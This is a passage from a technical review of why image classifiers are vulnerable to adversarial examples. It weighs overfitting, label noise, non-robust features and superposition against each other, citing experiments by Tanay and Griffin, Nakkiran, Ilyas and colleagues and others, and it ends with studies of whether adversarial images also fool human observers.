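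Other theorems are meant to prove that adversarial examples are inevitable for every classifier. Daniely and Schacham describe one result showing that if inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, ball or cube, any division into a few sizeable classes puts most inputs close to another class. Photographs, however, are not spread evenly over a cube. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that the classes in standard image datasets are well separated in pixel space, and points to people as examples of robust classifiers. If this is right, a robust classifier exists for these images and training fails to find it, possibly because of overfitting.

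### Tilting a boundary to fit bad images

In 2016, Tanay and Griffin proposed a mechanism by which overfitting could produce adversarial examples even in a linear classifier. They start from the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images in each of two classes and assigns a new image to the class with the closer average. Its boundary runs midway between the two averages, at right angles to the line that joins them. Tanay and Griffin treat this boundary as the hardest to attack, and they measure how vulnerable any other linear classifier is by the angle between its weight vector and the centroid classifier's.

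Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting a classifier's boundary along a direction in which images hardly vary changes almost none of their labels but brings the boundary much closer to them. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the images vary a thousand times less in the tilting direction than across the boundary. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes only 0.2% of the labels. If these angles are measured from the centroid classifier's boundary, the distance from an average image to the boundary shrinks by a factor of about six.

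A learning algorithm is unlikely to tilt its boundary like this unless doing so improves its fit to the training set. Tanay and Griffin illustrated this with a task in which each image measured 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the noise and use the right half. Fooling it required turning the right half grey, a change that a person would also see. The task is also a counterexample to the idea that linear behavior in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples.

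They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. Any sensible boundary puts half of these on the wrong side, so its error can be no lower than 2.5%. With regularization, the classifier made almost all of these errors, and its weight vector stayed within 3 degrees of the centroid classifier's. Without regularization, it used tiny differences between the noise images to fit every one of them, and the angle rose to 87 degrees. A barely visible, noise-like perturbation was then enough to fool it. The training images and the type of model were the same in both runs, so the difference came from how closely the model fitted the noise images.

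The same pattern appeared with real digits, but less clearly. Tanay and Griffin trained seven classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, each with a different strength of regularization. The angle rose from about 4 degrees with the strongest regularization to 83 degrees with the weakest. With the three weakest settings, the training error approached zero while the test error increased, a standard sign of overfitting. Between the strongest and the middle settings, however, the angle and the test accuracy rose together, so some of the extra vulnerability came with improved accuracy rather than overfitting.

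Tanay and Griffin suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks come from a nonlinear form of boundary tilting, caused by overfitting. Their main evidence is that the perturbations in deep networks, like those in the overfitted linear models, are faint and look like random noise.

One of their own experiments makes the hypothesis look weaker. Before training, they rescaled the pixels in a standard way so that each varied by the same amount, and they chose the regularization that gave the best accuracy. The test error was only 1.2%, slightly better than without the rescaling, but the angle was about 86 degrees. After a more thorough rescaling, called whitening, the test error was 1.5%, and a change of the order of $10^{-18}$ could flip a label. So the boundary can tilt almost as far as possible in a classifier that does very well on new digits. Comparing training and test accuracy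 would not reveal the tilt, nor would tuning the regularization for accuracy remove it.

### Black and white squares

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) gives a cleaner demonstration with a deep network whose task is to tell black squares from white ones. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, with every pixel at −1 for black or +1 for white. Nakkiran adds random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel and gives 10% of the images the wrong label.

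A linear classifier that adds up the pixels solves this task and withstands max-norm perturbations of up to 0.9, enough to turn a white square almost mid-grey. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of the images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01, a ninetieth of what the linear classifier withstands, could then change the network's prediction on almost every test image.

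Both kinds of noise are essential. The network would have nothing to memorize without wrong labels, and no classifier could give one white square a different label from the rest if pixel noise didn't make them all slightly different. The network can pick out the mislabeled squares only if its output changes very steeply between nearly identical images, and this steepness makes it vulnerable almost everywhere.

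Early stopping supports this account. When Nakkiran stopped training a network after one pass through the data, the network was robust, because it had learned the difference between black and white but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. The architecture, image size and task were the same as in the vulnerable network, so none of them can have caused the vulnerability on its own.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted the squares as a neat demonstration that overfitting can create adversarial examples. They had not claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns in the data, and they argued that fixing flaws of this kind would not remove those that do. The example is also extreme, because one label in ten is wrong at random and the images are plain black or white with added noise.

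### Wrong labels in real datasets

Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so memorizing them could matter for real classifiers. They also proved a general version of the effect. Suppose the images form small clusters of radius $\rho$, each containing only one class, and each training label is wrong with a certain probability. Given enough training images, every cluster will contain a mislabeled one. A classifier that fits the training set perfectly must misclassify that image, so every other image in the cluster is within $2\rho$ of a misclassified one.

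For $N$ equally likely clusters and a label error rate of $\eta$, the number of training images needed is

$$m\ge\frac{N}{\eta}\ln\frac{N}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 100 clusters and 1% wrong labels, about 76,000 images are enough to make every image vulnerable with 95% probability. More data makes things worse here, because each cluster collects more errors for the model to memorize.

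The theorem holds for any classifier, including one that is right everywhere except exactly at the mislabeled training images. Such a classifier would have isolated errors close to every image and practically perfect test accuracy. These errors closely resemble the pockets proposed in 2013, and fitting the mislabeled images answers Tanay and Griffin's question about what could create them. Real networks don't necessarily have such isolated errors, since the noise tests found broader regions of error around most adversarial images.

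The theorem's weak point is the size of its clusters. For an attack to be invisible, $2\rho$ must be very small, but two different photographs of a dog are usually much farther apart than any invisible perturbation. Covering real photographs would therefore take an enormous number of clusters, and the formula would require far more training images than anyone has. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorized noise alone would make them.

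They therefore looked for a second cause and found one in the kind of boundary a model can draw. In one of their constructions, points lie in short intervals on a line, and the correct label depends on binary digits of the nearest whole number. A classifier built from such digits can't fit the wrong labels in the training data, but it still learns the correct rule and resists every shift of less than a quarter of a unit. A classifier built from arbitrary intervals can fit all the training labels and still be perfectly accurate on new points. But with enough training data, any interval classifier that does both makes errors on at least 10% of inputs under attack, no matter how small the perturbation budget.

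In their experiments, networks that had fitted noisier labels were easier to attack, but removing the wrong labels was not enough to make a network robust. Adversarially trained networks did not fit some of the mislabeled images, which is consistent with memorization being harmful. They also failed to fit some unusual but correctly labeled images, such as a rare kind of dog, which partly explains why they are less accurate on ordinary test images.

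*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of the theorem, but finds in experiments that human labeling mistakes reduce robustness less than random label flips at the same rate. This is probably because people mostly mislabel ambiguous images, and a model can fit those wrong labels without bending its decision boundary into the middle of a class.

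### Perfect labels and too little data

Fitting the training data exactly can be harmful even when every label is correct. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) shows this with inputs that are single numbers between −1 and 1. In the simplest case, the $n$ training points are evenly spaced and all have the label +1, so the correct function is constant.

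The model is a sum of waves of many frequencies, with far more waves than training points. Some of the high-frequency waves have the same value at every training point, so they fit the data as well as a constant does. The standard fitting rule is to take the solution with the smallest weights, which spreads the signal over the constant and all of these waves. The fitted function equals 1 at each training point and stays just above zero almost everywhere else, but dips below zero right beside the training points.

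A new input almost never lands in a dip, so the model classifies nearly everything correctly, but an attacker who can move an input by $1/n$ can always reach a dip. In a more general version of the model, the ordinary error rate goes to zero as the amount of data grows, while the error rate under attack can go to one. The same family of functions contains robust solutions, including some that fit every training point, but the fitting rule doesn't produce them. The dips are pockets of error that occur even though the model has no wrong labels and its input is not high-dimensional.

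According to Daniely and Schacham, Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning a robust classifier may take more examples than learning an ordinary one. A network may therefore have enough training data for excellent test accuracy but too little to learn how to classify slightly altered images.

Adversarial training allows a direct test on photographs because it trains the network to be robust. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reported that continuing this training past a certain point raises robust accuracy on the training images but lowers it on test images. This is ordinary overfitting applied to robust accuracy, unlike the "catastrophic overfitting" described earlier, which destroys robustness even on the training images. Stopping at the best point prevents the later loss, but robust accuracy still remains below ordinary accuracy.

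### How much of the overfitting explanation survives?

Overfitting alone does not explain adversarial examples. Networks with random weights have them without any training. Among trained models, the 2013 attack succeeded even on a linear classifier that showed no sign of overfitting.

However, the constructed examples do refute a common argument against the overfitting explanation. Shalizi and others reasoned that networks which do well on new images can't be overfitting in any obvious sense. In the models of Sanyal and Narang and their colleagues, a classifier fits its training set too closely and is almost perfectly accurate on new inputs, but still misclassifies points very close to them. High test accuracy therefore rules out only the kind of overfitting that lowers test accuracy, and the word can cover other kinds.

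It is uncertain how much this less visible kind of overfitting contributes to the errors of ordinary image networks. The squares and the half-noise images show large effects because their designers put in a lot of noise and little else. Real labels contain fewer and milder errors, and correcting them doesn't make networks robust. Accidents of one training sample also can't explain why adversarial examples transfer to a network trained on other images, although they may partly explain why transfer in the 2013 experiment was strongest between networks that shared their training images. On this evidence, overfitting makes many networks easier to fool but is probably not the main reason they can be fooled.

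## Experiments that train on the perturbations themselves

If overfitting isn't the main reason that networks can be fooled, the perturbations may exploit something that helps to classify images. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training new networks on adversarial examples with the wrong labels. If the perturbations worked only because of quirks in one network, training on them shouldn't help another network classify real images. But the new networks did learn to classify unmodified photographs, and researchers still disagree about exactly what the networks learned.

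### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, for instance one that measures how furry the image looks. They rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0,$$

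where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. A useful feature is robust if it still tends to agree with the label after the most damaging change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

A feature can predict the class almost perfectly and still fail under a small perturbation, as in this invented example. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose each value is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus 0.05 in one class and minus 0.05 in the other. A single value identifies the class 52% of the time, but the sum of all the values does so 99.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, can turn the pattern of one class into that of the other,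 which makes the sum wrong 99.7% of the time.

As in the linear explanation, faint changes add up over many pixels. But the cause here is a faint pattern in the images themselves, not the way networks compute, and a classifier that ignored the pattern would be less accurate. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so it does not favor visible ears over an equally useful pattern that nobody can see.

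Ilyas and colleagues analyzed this mathematically for two classes of points scattered around the averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The most accurate classifier uses the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where the covariance $\Sigma$ describes how much the points vary in each direction. Suppose the averages are at ±1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and at ±0.1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second direction separates the classes better and gets 40 times the weight, but the averages are only 0.2 apart along it. Tanay and Griffin had blamed overfitting for boundaries that tilt along directions in which images hardly vary. In this model, the tilt also improves accuracy on new data. Adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if the points varied more in every direction, which reduces the weight of the second direction most.

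### Learning from wrong labels

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a target class $t$ and use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the network answer $t$.
3. Replace the image's correct label with $t$.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and their new labels, then test it on the untouched test images with their correct labels.

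The perturbations had an L2 budget of 0.5, or about 2.3 grey levels per value if spread evenly. These changes are so small that nearly every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. With random targets, an image's visible content is unrelated to its new label. With fixed targets, every class gets the label of the next class on the list, so all the birds are labeled "cat". The visible content is misleading in this case, because a network that learns to label birds as cats will mislabel every unmodified bird image. The researchers repeated both experiments on Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

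| Labels in the training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, images unaltered | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The accuracy of 63.3% shows that the perturbations towards "cat" contain a pattern that also occurs in photographs of cats that neither network had seen. If the perturbations had exploited only noise that the first network had fitted in its training sample, the new network could still have learned to recognize them, since they are in every training image labeled "cat". But unmodified photographs of cats would not contain that noise, so the new network would have got only about 10% of the test set right with random targets, and less with fixed ones.

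Two networks might make the same mistake on an altered image even if the alteration had nothing to do with real members of the wrong class, so transfer experiments cannot show such a connection.

With fixed targets, both the visible content and the perturbation predict the assigned label, so the new network could have learned from either. To find out which it used, Ilyas and colleagues also scored its answers against the shifted labels, under which "cat" is the correct answer for an unmodified image of a bird. The answers matched the true class for 43.7% of test images and the shifted class for 16.2%. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Such a network relies much less on non-robust features, so its perturbations should contain few of them, and the new network learned from the visible content.

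The networks also correctly classified 55% of the images in CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, after training with random targets and 44% after training with fixed ones. Using newer images helped guard against accidental tuning to a familiar test set.

The new network was not trained on reliable labels, but the first network was, and the perturbations passed on some of what the first network had learned. The experiment shows that this information holds for new photographs, though it does not by itself show that all of it concerns patterns people can't see.

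### A training set without non-robust features

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. For each training image, they recorded the values in the layer just before the output of an adversarially trained network. They then altered an unrelated training image by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same values, and gave it the first image's label. The new image should contain the features the robust network uses, while whatever remains of the unrelated image should have no connection with the label. For comparison, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. The table gives accuracy on the untouched CIFAR-10 test images and on adversarial versions with two L2 budgets.

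| Training | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The last two networks were trained the same way on different images, so the difference in robustness must come from the images. This is good evidence that vulnerability is partly a property of the training data. But much of the original network's robustness was lost.

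Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a max-norm attack and found a larger loss. With a budget of 3/255, the network trained on the robustified images kept 42.2% accuracy, against 83.2% for adversarial training. With 8/255, a standard budget in the field, it kept only 2.0%, against 61.6%. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a max-norm budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to 1.74 on these images, about three and a half times the largest budget in the table. Ordinary training on such a dataset can produce some robustness, but it doesn't extend to attacks with a budget of 8/255.

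The gap may arise because the dataset protects against non-robust features but not against errors specific to one network. Crawford and colleagues tested this and found that most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also shifted the outputs of other networks trained the same way, so the non-robust features had apparently come back. When they used the supposedly robust network to build another dataset, its images looked like those built from an ordinary network. They argue that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, so training on a filtered dataset cannot force a network to use only the robust combination.

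### Leaked cues

Other researchers tested these claims with their own experiments, which the online journal Distill published in August 2019 in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the perturbations might also contain faint robust cues. To turn a dog into a plane, for example, an attack might make the whole picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. With random targets, nothing else that is visible predicts the label, so a new network could learn from even a very weak cue. Goh estimated that such cues explain at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%. When the perturbations came from a robust network, the experiment with random targets gave 25.2% accuracy, some 15 points above chance, probably because of leaked robust cues.

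Fixed targets answer this objection, because any leaked cue has to compete with a whole picture that points to the wrong class. With fixed targets, the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, 2021) also ran versions of the experiment on CIFAR-10, as did Nakkiran.

| Study | Random targets | Fixed targets, true class | Fixed targets, shifted class |
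|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, L2 budget 0.5 | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% | – |
| Springer and colleagues | 46.8% | 21.9% | – |
| Nakkiran, L2 budget 2.5 | – | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, max-norm budget 8/255 | – | 23.7% | 40.4% |

Every study found accuracy well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the basic effect is well supported. The evidence is weaker that the new network relies more on the hidden pattern than on the visible one. Ilyas and colleagues used this claim to answer the concern about leakage, and their own figures support it, but the last row of the table shows the opposite.

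To find out what the hidden patterns are, Springer and colleagues took networks trained with fixed wrong labels and tested them on robustified images, in which only robust features should predict the class. If the networks had learned hidden patterns unrelated to anything visible, they should have scored below chance, because training had paired the visible content with the wrong labels. They scored 11–14% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 22–24% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, about twice the chance level. Springer and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features respond to small visible details, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The CIFAR-10 margin is thin, but the ImageNet result is hard to explain if hidden and visible patterns are entirely separate.

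### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran looked for adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern at all. The attack targets one network $f$, but it also uses ten other networks $f_i$ of the same design, each trained from a different random start. It searches for a perturbation that lowers

$$\text{loss}_f(x+\delta,\,t)+\tfrac{1}{10}\textstyle\sum_i \text{loss}_{f_i}(x+\delta,\,y),$$

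so $f$ should answer with the wrong label $t$ while the other ten keep giving the correct label $y$. If the ten networks know the real pattern for class $t$, adding it would raise the second term.

With a max-norm budget of 8/255, this attack succeeded on 98.6% of images. An eleventh network, not used in the search, gave the target label for only 0.8% of them. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with the new perturbations. The resulting network predicted the true class for 2.5% of unmodified test images and the shifted class for 75.9%, so it had learned almost entirely from the visible content rather than the perturbations. Crawford and colleagues confirmed the result, with test accuracies of 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for fixed ones.

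So the same network has adversarial examples of both kinds, and the attack method determines which kind an attacker finds. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, since they had claimed only that useful non-robust features are partly responsible for adversarial examples. They also noted that a new network could learn nothing from the examples made not to transfer, as their account of transfer predicts.

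"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" had already tested whether shared non-robust features explain transfer, by training five network designs on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that did best on the unmodified test set were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often when the designs were trained on ordinary data instead. If shared non-robust features cause transfer, a design that easily learns the ResNet-50's features should also share its weaknesses. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples fit the same trend. But five designs are a small sample, and a general similarity to the ResNet-50 could produce the same correlation even if non-robust features were not the cause.

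Nakkiran also objected to the definition of non-robust features, which he considers empty because every dataset has features that meet it. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes how such a feature can arise when a robust feature, such as the shape of an ear, is mixed with a meaningless term that an attacker can change at will. The mixture still predicts the label on ordinary images but fails under attack, even though its useful part is robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formulas allow this, but reply that it can't explain their experiments, because an attacker would only need to change the meaningless term, and a network trained on such changes would learn nothing about real images.

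Nakkiran pointed out that the experiment also has a practical consequence. If someone perturbs every training image towards the next class but leaves the labels correct, a network trained on these images learns to associate each class's hidden pattern with the label of the class before it. It will then tend to label an unaltered image of a cat as a bird. By symmetry with the original experiment, the network should make this kind of error on 43.7% of images, even though every training label was correct and no person could see the changes.

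### How many are model-specific?

Nakkiran's attack needed an extra term to find perturbations without useful patterns, which suggests that ordinary attacks mostly find perturbations that contain them. Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. For each attacked network, they trained four more from different random starts and averaged their outputs. They measured how far the perturbation moved this average with the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and divided the result by the typical distance between the outputs for real images of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changes the average output as much as replacing a real image of one class with a real image of the other. If the score is near 0, the output hardly changes and the adversarial example is model-specific.

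The table gives the results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, counting only examples that fooled the attacked network.

| Budget | Score below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With the 0.05 threshold, about half of the successful examples are model-specific at 1/255, and almost none are at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that model-specific errors often lie closer to an image, and that attacks switch to shared patterns when larger perturbations are allowed. This would explain why the smallest perturbations transferred poorly in 2013, and it gives the old idea of pockets a limited role.

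The exact shares at small budgets deserve some caution because they depend strongly on the threshold, which has no natural value. A perturbation that uses a shared pattern can also score low if it is too weak to change the other networks' outputs much. In the 2013 experiment, merely enlarging the perturbations made far more of them transfer.

Two further tests suggest that the difference is real. Crawford and colleagues took adversarial images with a budget of 16/255 and applied the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the correct label.

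The other test used sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It cut the model-specific share at 1/255 from 51.4% to 9.2%. But the average L2 perturbation needed to change the shared patterns stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. The method reduced one kind of error but not the other, which is good evidence that they have different causes.

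### Useful for which kind of learning?

All of these experiments measure usefulness by training a network on labeled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that this measure is too narrow, and that a truly useful feature should also help a network that learns in other ways.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features" used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained networks on them with three techniques that use no labels. One trains a network to recognize two altered copies of an image as the same image, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove noise. A linear classifier was then trained on each network's internal values, and its accuracy was divided by that of a network trained in the same way on the original images. The lowest ratio across these techniques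 and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained with different techniques, even if the design was the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for supervised training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images to produce a chosen label. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because networks used non-robust features to classify untouched test photographs, where nobody had planted them.

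The 0.307 has another possible explanation. An image in the non-robust dataset looks like an unrelated photograph with a faint pattern added. A network that learns without labels is likely to focus on the photograph, which dominates the image but has nothing to do with the class. It may ignore the faint pattern even if that pattern reliably indicates the class in real photographs. The transfer result does not depend on such constructed images, so it is better evidence that the learning method affects which fragile patterns a network uses.

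### Could crowded storage be the cause?

A rival explanation concerns how a network stores features. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If the layer stores feature $j$ with strength $x_j$ along a direction $w_j$ of length 1, then reading off feature $i$ gives

$$w_i\cdot\sum_j x_j w_j = x_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j.$$

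The second term is interference. It would vanish if all the directions were at right angles, but the space has too few dimensions for that. An attacker can use it by changing many other features slightly, each in the direction that raises the reading of feature $i$. With 1,000 other features, overlaps of 0.05 and changes of 0.02, the reading rises by 1.

Elhage and colleagues found that small autoencoders were more vulnerable when they represented more features per dimension. This is a correlation, and an attacker has more features to manipulate in a network that has learned more of them, whether or not those features interfere with each other. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because an autoencoder of this kind without superposition does little more than copy its input, which makes it robust almost by design.

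Researchers disagree about what superposition predicts for larger networks. If narrow layers have to pack their features more tightly, deep and narrow networks should be easier to fool than shallow and wide ones of the same size. Huang and colleagues (2022) found the reverse. But it isn't clear that a narrow network has more superposition than a wide one with the same number of units.

Interference alone also does not easily explain the main experiment. If a perturbation towards "cat" consisted of traces of many unrelated features that happen to interfere with "cat" in one network, images of real cats would not contain those traces, and a new network trained on such perturbations would fail on the test set. Superposition therefore more plausibly explains the model-specific examples than the ones from which a new network can learn to classify real images.

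### Can a predictive pattern be an artifact?

Buckner thinks non-robust features could be artifacts in the same sense as a lens flare, useful for prediction but partly created by the processing. He also gives an example from signal processing. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps from one level to another, but the sum overshoots the true level next to the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but doesn't remove it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives a false value for the signal at that point.

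A pattern is not necessarily an artifact just because people cannot see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour-sensing cell and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us, and those contrasts may determine which mates they choose. What counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose. For example, lens flares are part of the picture when a film director adds them deliberately.

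Buckner proposes intervention as one test of whether a predictive pattern is an artifact. Flickering sunlight in one forest regularly gave him the visual disturbance that comes with migraine when he cycled a route in Germany. The disturbance predicted the forest perfectly, but treating it with medication would not have changed the forest. In protein research, by contrast, a pattern that lets scientists produce a particular fold would be hard to dismiss as an artifact, even if no one understood it. The test is hard to apply to photographs, because changing the pixels changes the picture but not the animal it shows.

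Buckner's other test, triangulation, gives a mixed result for non-robust features. They appear in networks with different random starts and designs, so they are not products of a single network. But three years after Buckner wrote, Li and colleagues found that they transfer poorly between training techniques, which suggests that some of them depend on training with labels.

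## Experiments with human observers

If adversarial perturbations were arbitrary noise that happens to cause a network to make mistakes, they should not push people towards any particular wrong answer. The experiments that test this are easy to misread because they concern three different claims: that people notice an image has been altered, that they can guess which wrong label a network gave it, and that their own judgment moves towards that label.

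People notice the larger perturbations. They can guess the network's label for some images, though much less reliably than the first reports suggested. Perturbations made using ordinary networks also shift people's judgments, but the effect is small and appears when people see the image only briefly or are forced to choose an answer.

Noticing a perturbation is the weakest evidence against the noise explanation, since people can see random noise too. How large a perturbation must be before people notice it also depends on the test. In a survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants first saw an example of a highly perturbed image, with a budget of 8/255. They then judged whether each of 50 images was perturbed, with budgets from zero to 8/255. Such tests need unaltered images because some people who expect a trick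 will call any picture altered. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for these tests, has every participant rate both real and altered images.

### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people on three choices: cat or dog, spider or snake, and broccoli or cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns. With so little time, people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, which makes a small additional effect easier to measure.

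The researchers designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once. They let each pixel value change by up to 32 grey levels, enough to be visible on the screen. They also blurred the input to some of the networks roughly as the eye does, more strongly away from the center. The attack succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time on two networks that they had not used to design it. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This hardly changes the perturbation's overall statistics, but the upside-down perturbations changed the two networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

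Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial photographs than on the unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later analysed all three choices and estimated that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the adversarial photographs than on the control (95% confidence interval). The calculation appears to treat 91 results from 38 people as independent, so the interval may be too narrow.

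The extra errors do not prove that people saw the wrong animal, because a perturbation that lines up with the edges of a cat may hide more of the cat than the same perturbation upside down. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was still higher on adversarial images (13.5%) than on the control (8.9%). They accepted that hidden detail could explain part of the 2018 result.

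Another part of the experiment avoids this problem by making both answers wrong. For example, Elsayed and colleagues perturbed a photograph of an airplane towards "dog" by up to 40 grey levels and let people answer only "cat" or "dog". Poor image quality would not favor either answer. If the perturbation had no effect on people, they would have picked the targeted label half the time, but they picked it significantly more often for all three pairs of classes. The bias was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

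People with unlimited time generally still recognized the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback connections in the brain, which the attacked networks lack, may protect people from adversarial examples, or may only stop these particular examples from transferring to people. But feedback is unlikely to be the whole difference between human and machine vision, since Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, trace differences in ordinary object recognition to an early stage of processing.

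### Guessing what the machine said

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. They ran eight experiments online with 1,800 people, and each picture stayed visible until the participant answered. Some of the pictures were abstract patterns or looked like television static, and other researchers had evolved these by computer until a network classified them as objects with high confidence. Many of the pictures, including these, were not slightly altered photographs.

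Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often participants agreed with the machine on average.

| Pictures and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
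| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, but asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static, 8 pictures to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

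The share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance gives a very different impression from the share of pictures on which they matched it. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. By this rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as above chance. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on half or more of the pictures.

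Average agreement was nevertheless above chance in every experiment. The result for digits, the most relevant to ordinary adversarial examples, was only 5 points above chance, even though the attack had altered as many as 14% of the pixels. Agreement was much higher for the altered patches, but some of them looked like miniature pictures of the object the machine classified them as.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour and rough shape to rule out labels. One pattern, which a network labelled a volcano, contains a bright orange curve. "Volcano" is an easy guess if the other options are random, but harder if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". With ten patterns and 100 people in each condition, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were similar-looking, compared with 25% expected by chance.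 The network had assigned each label, from a thousand options, with over 99% confidence.

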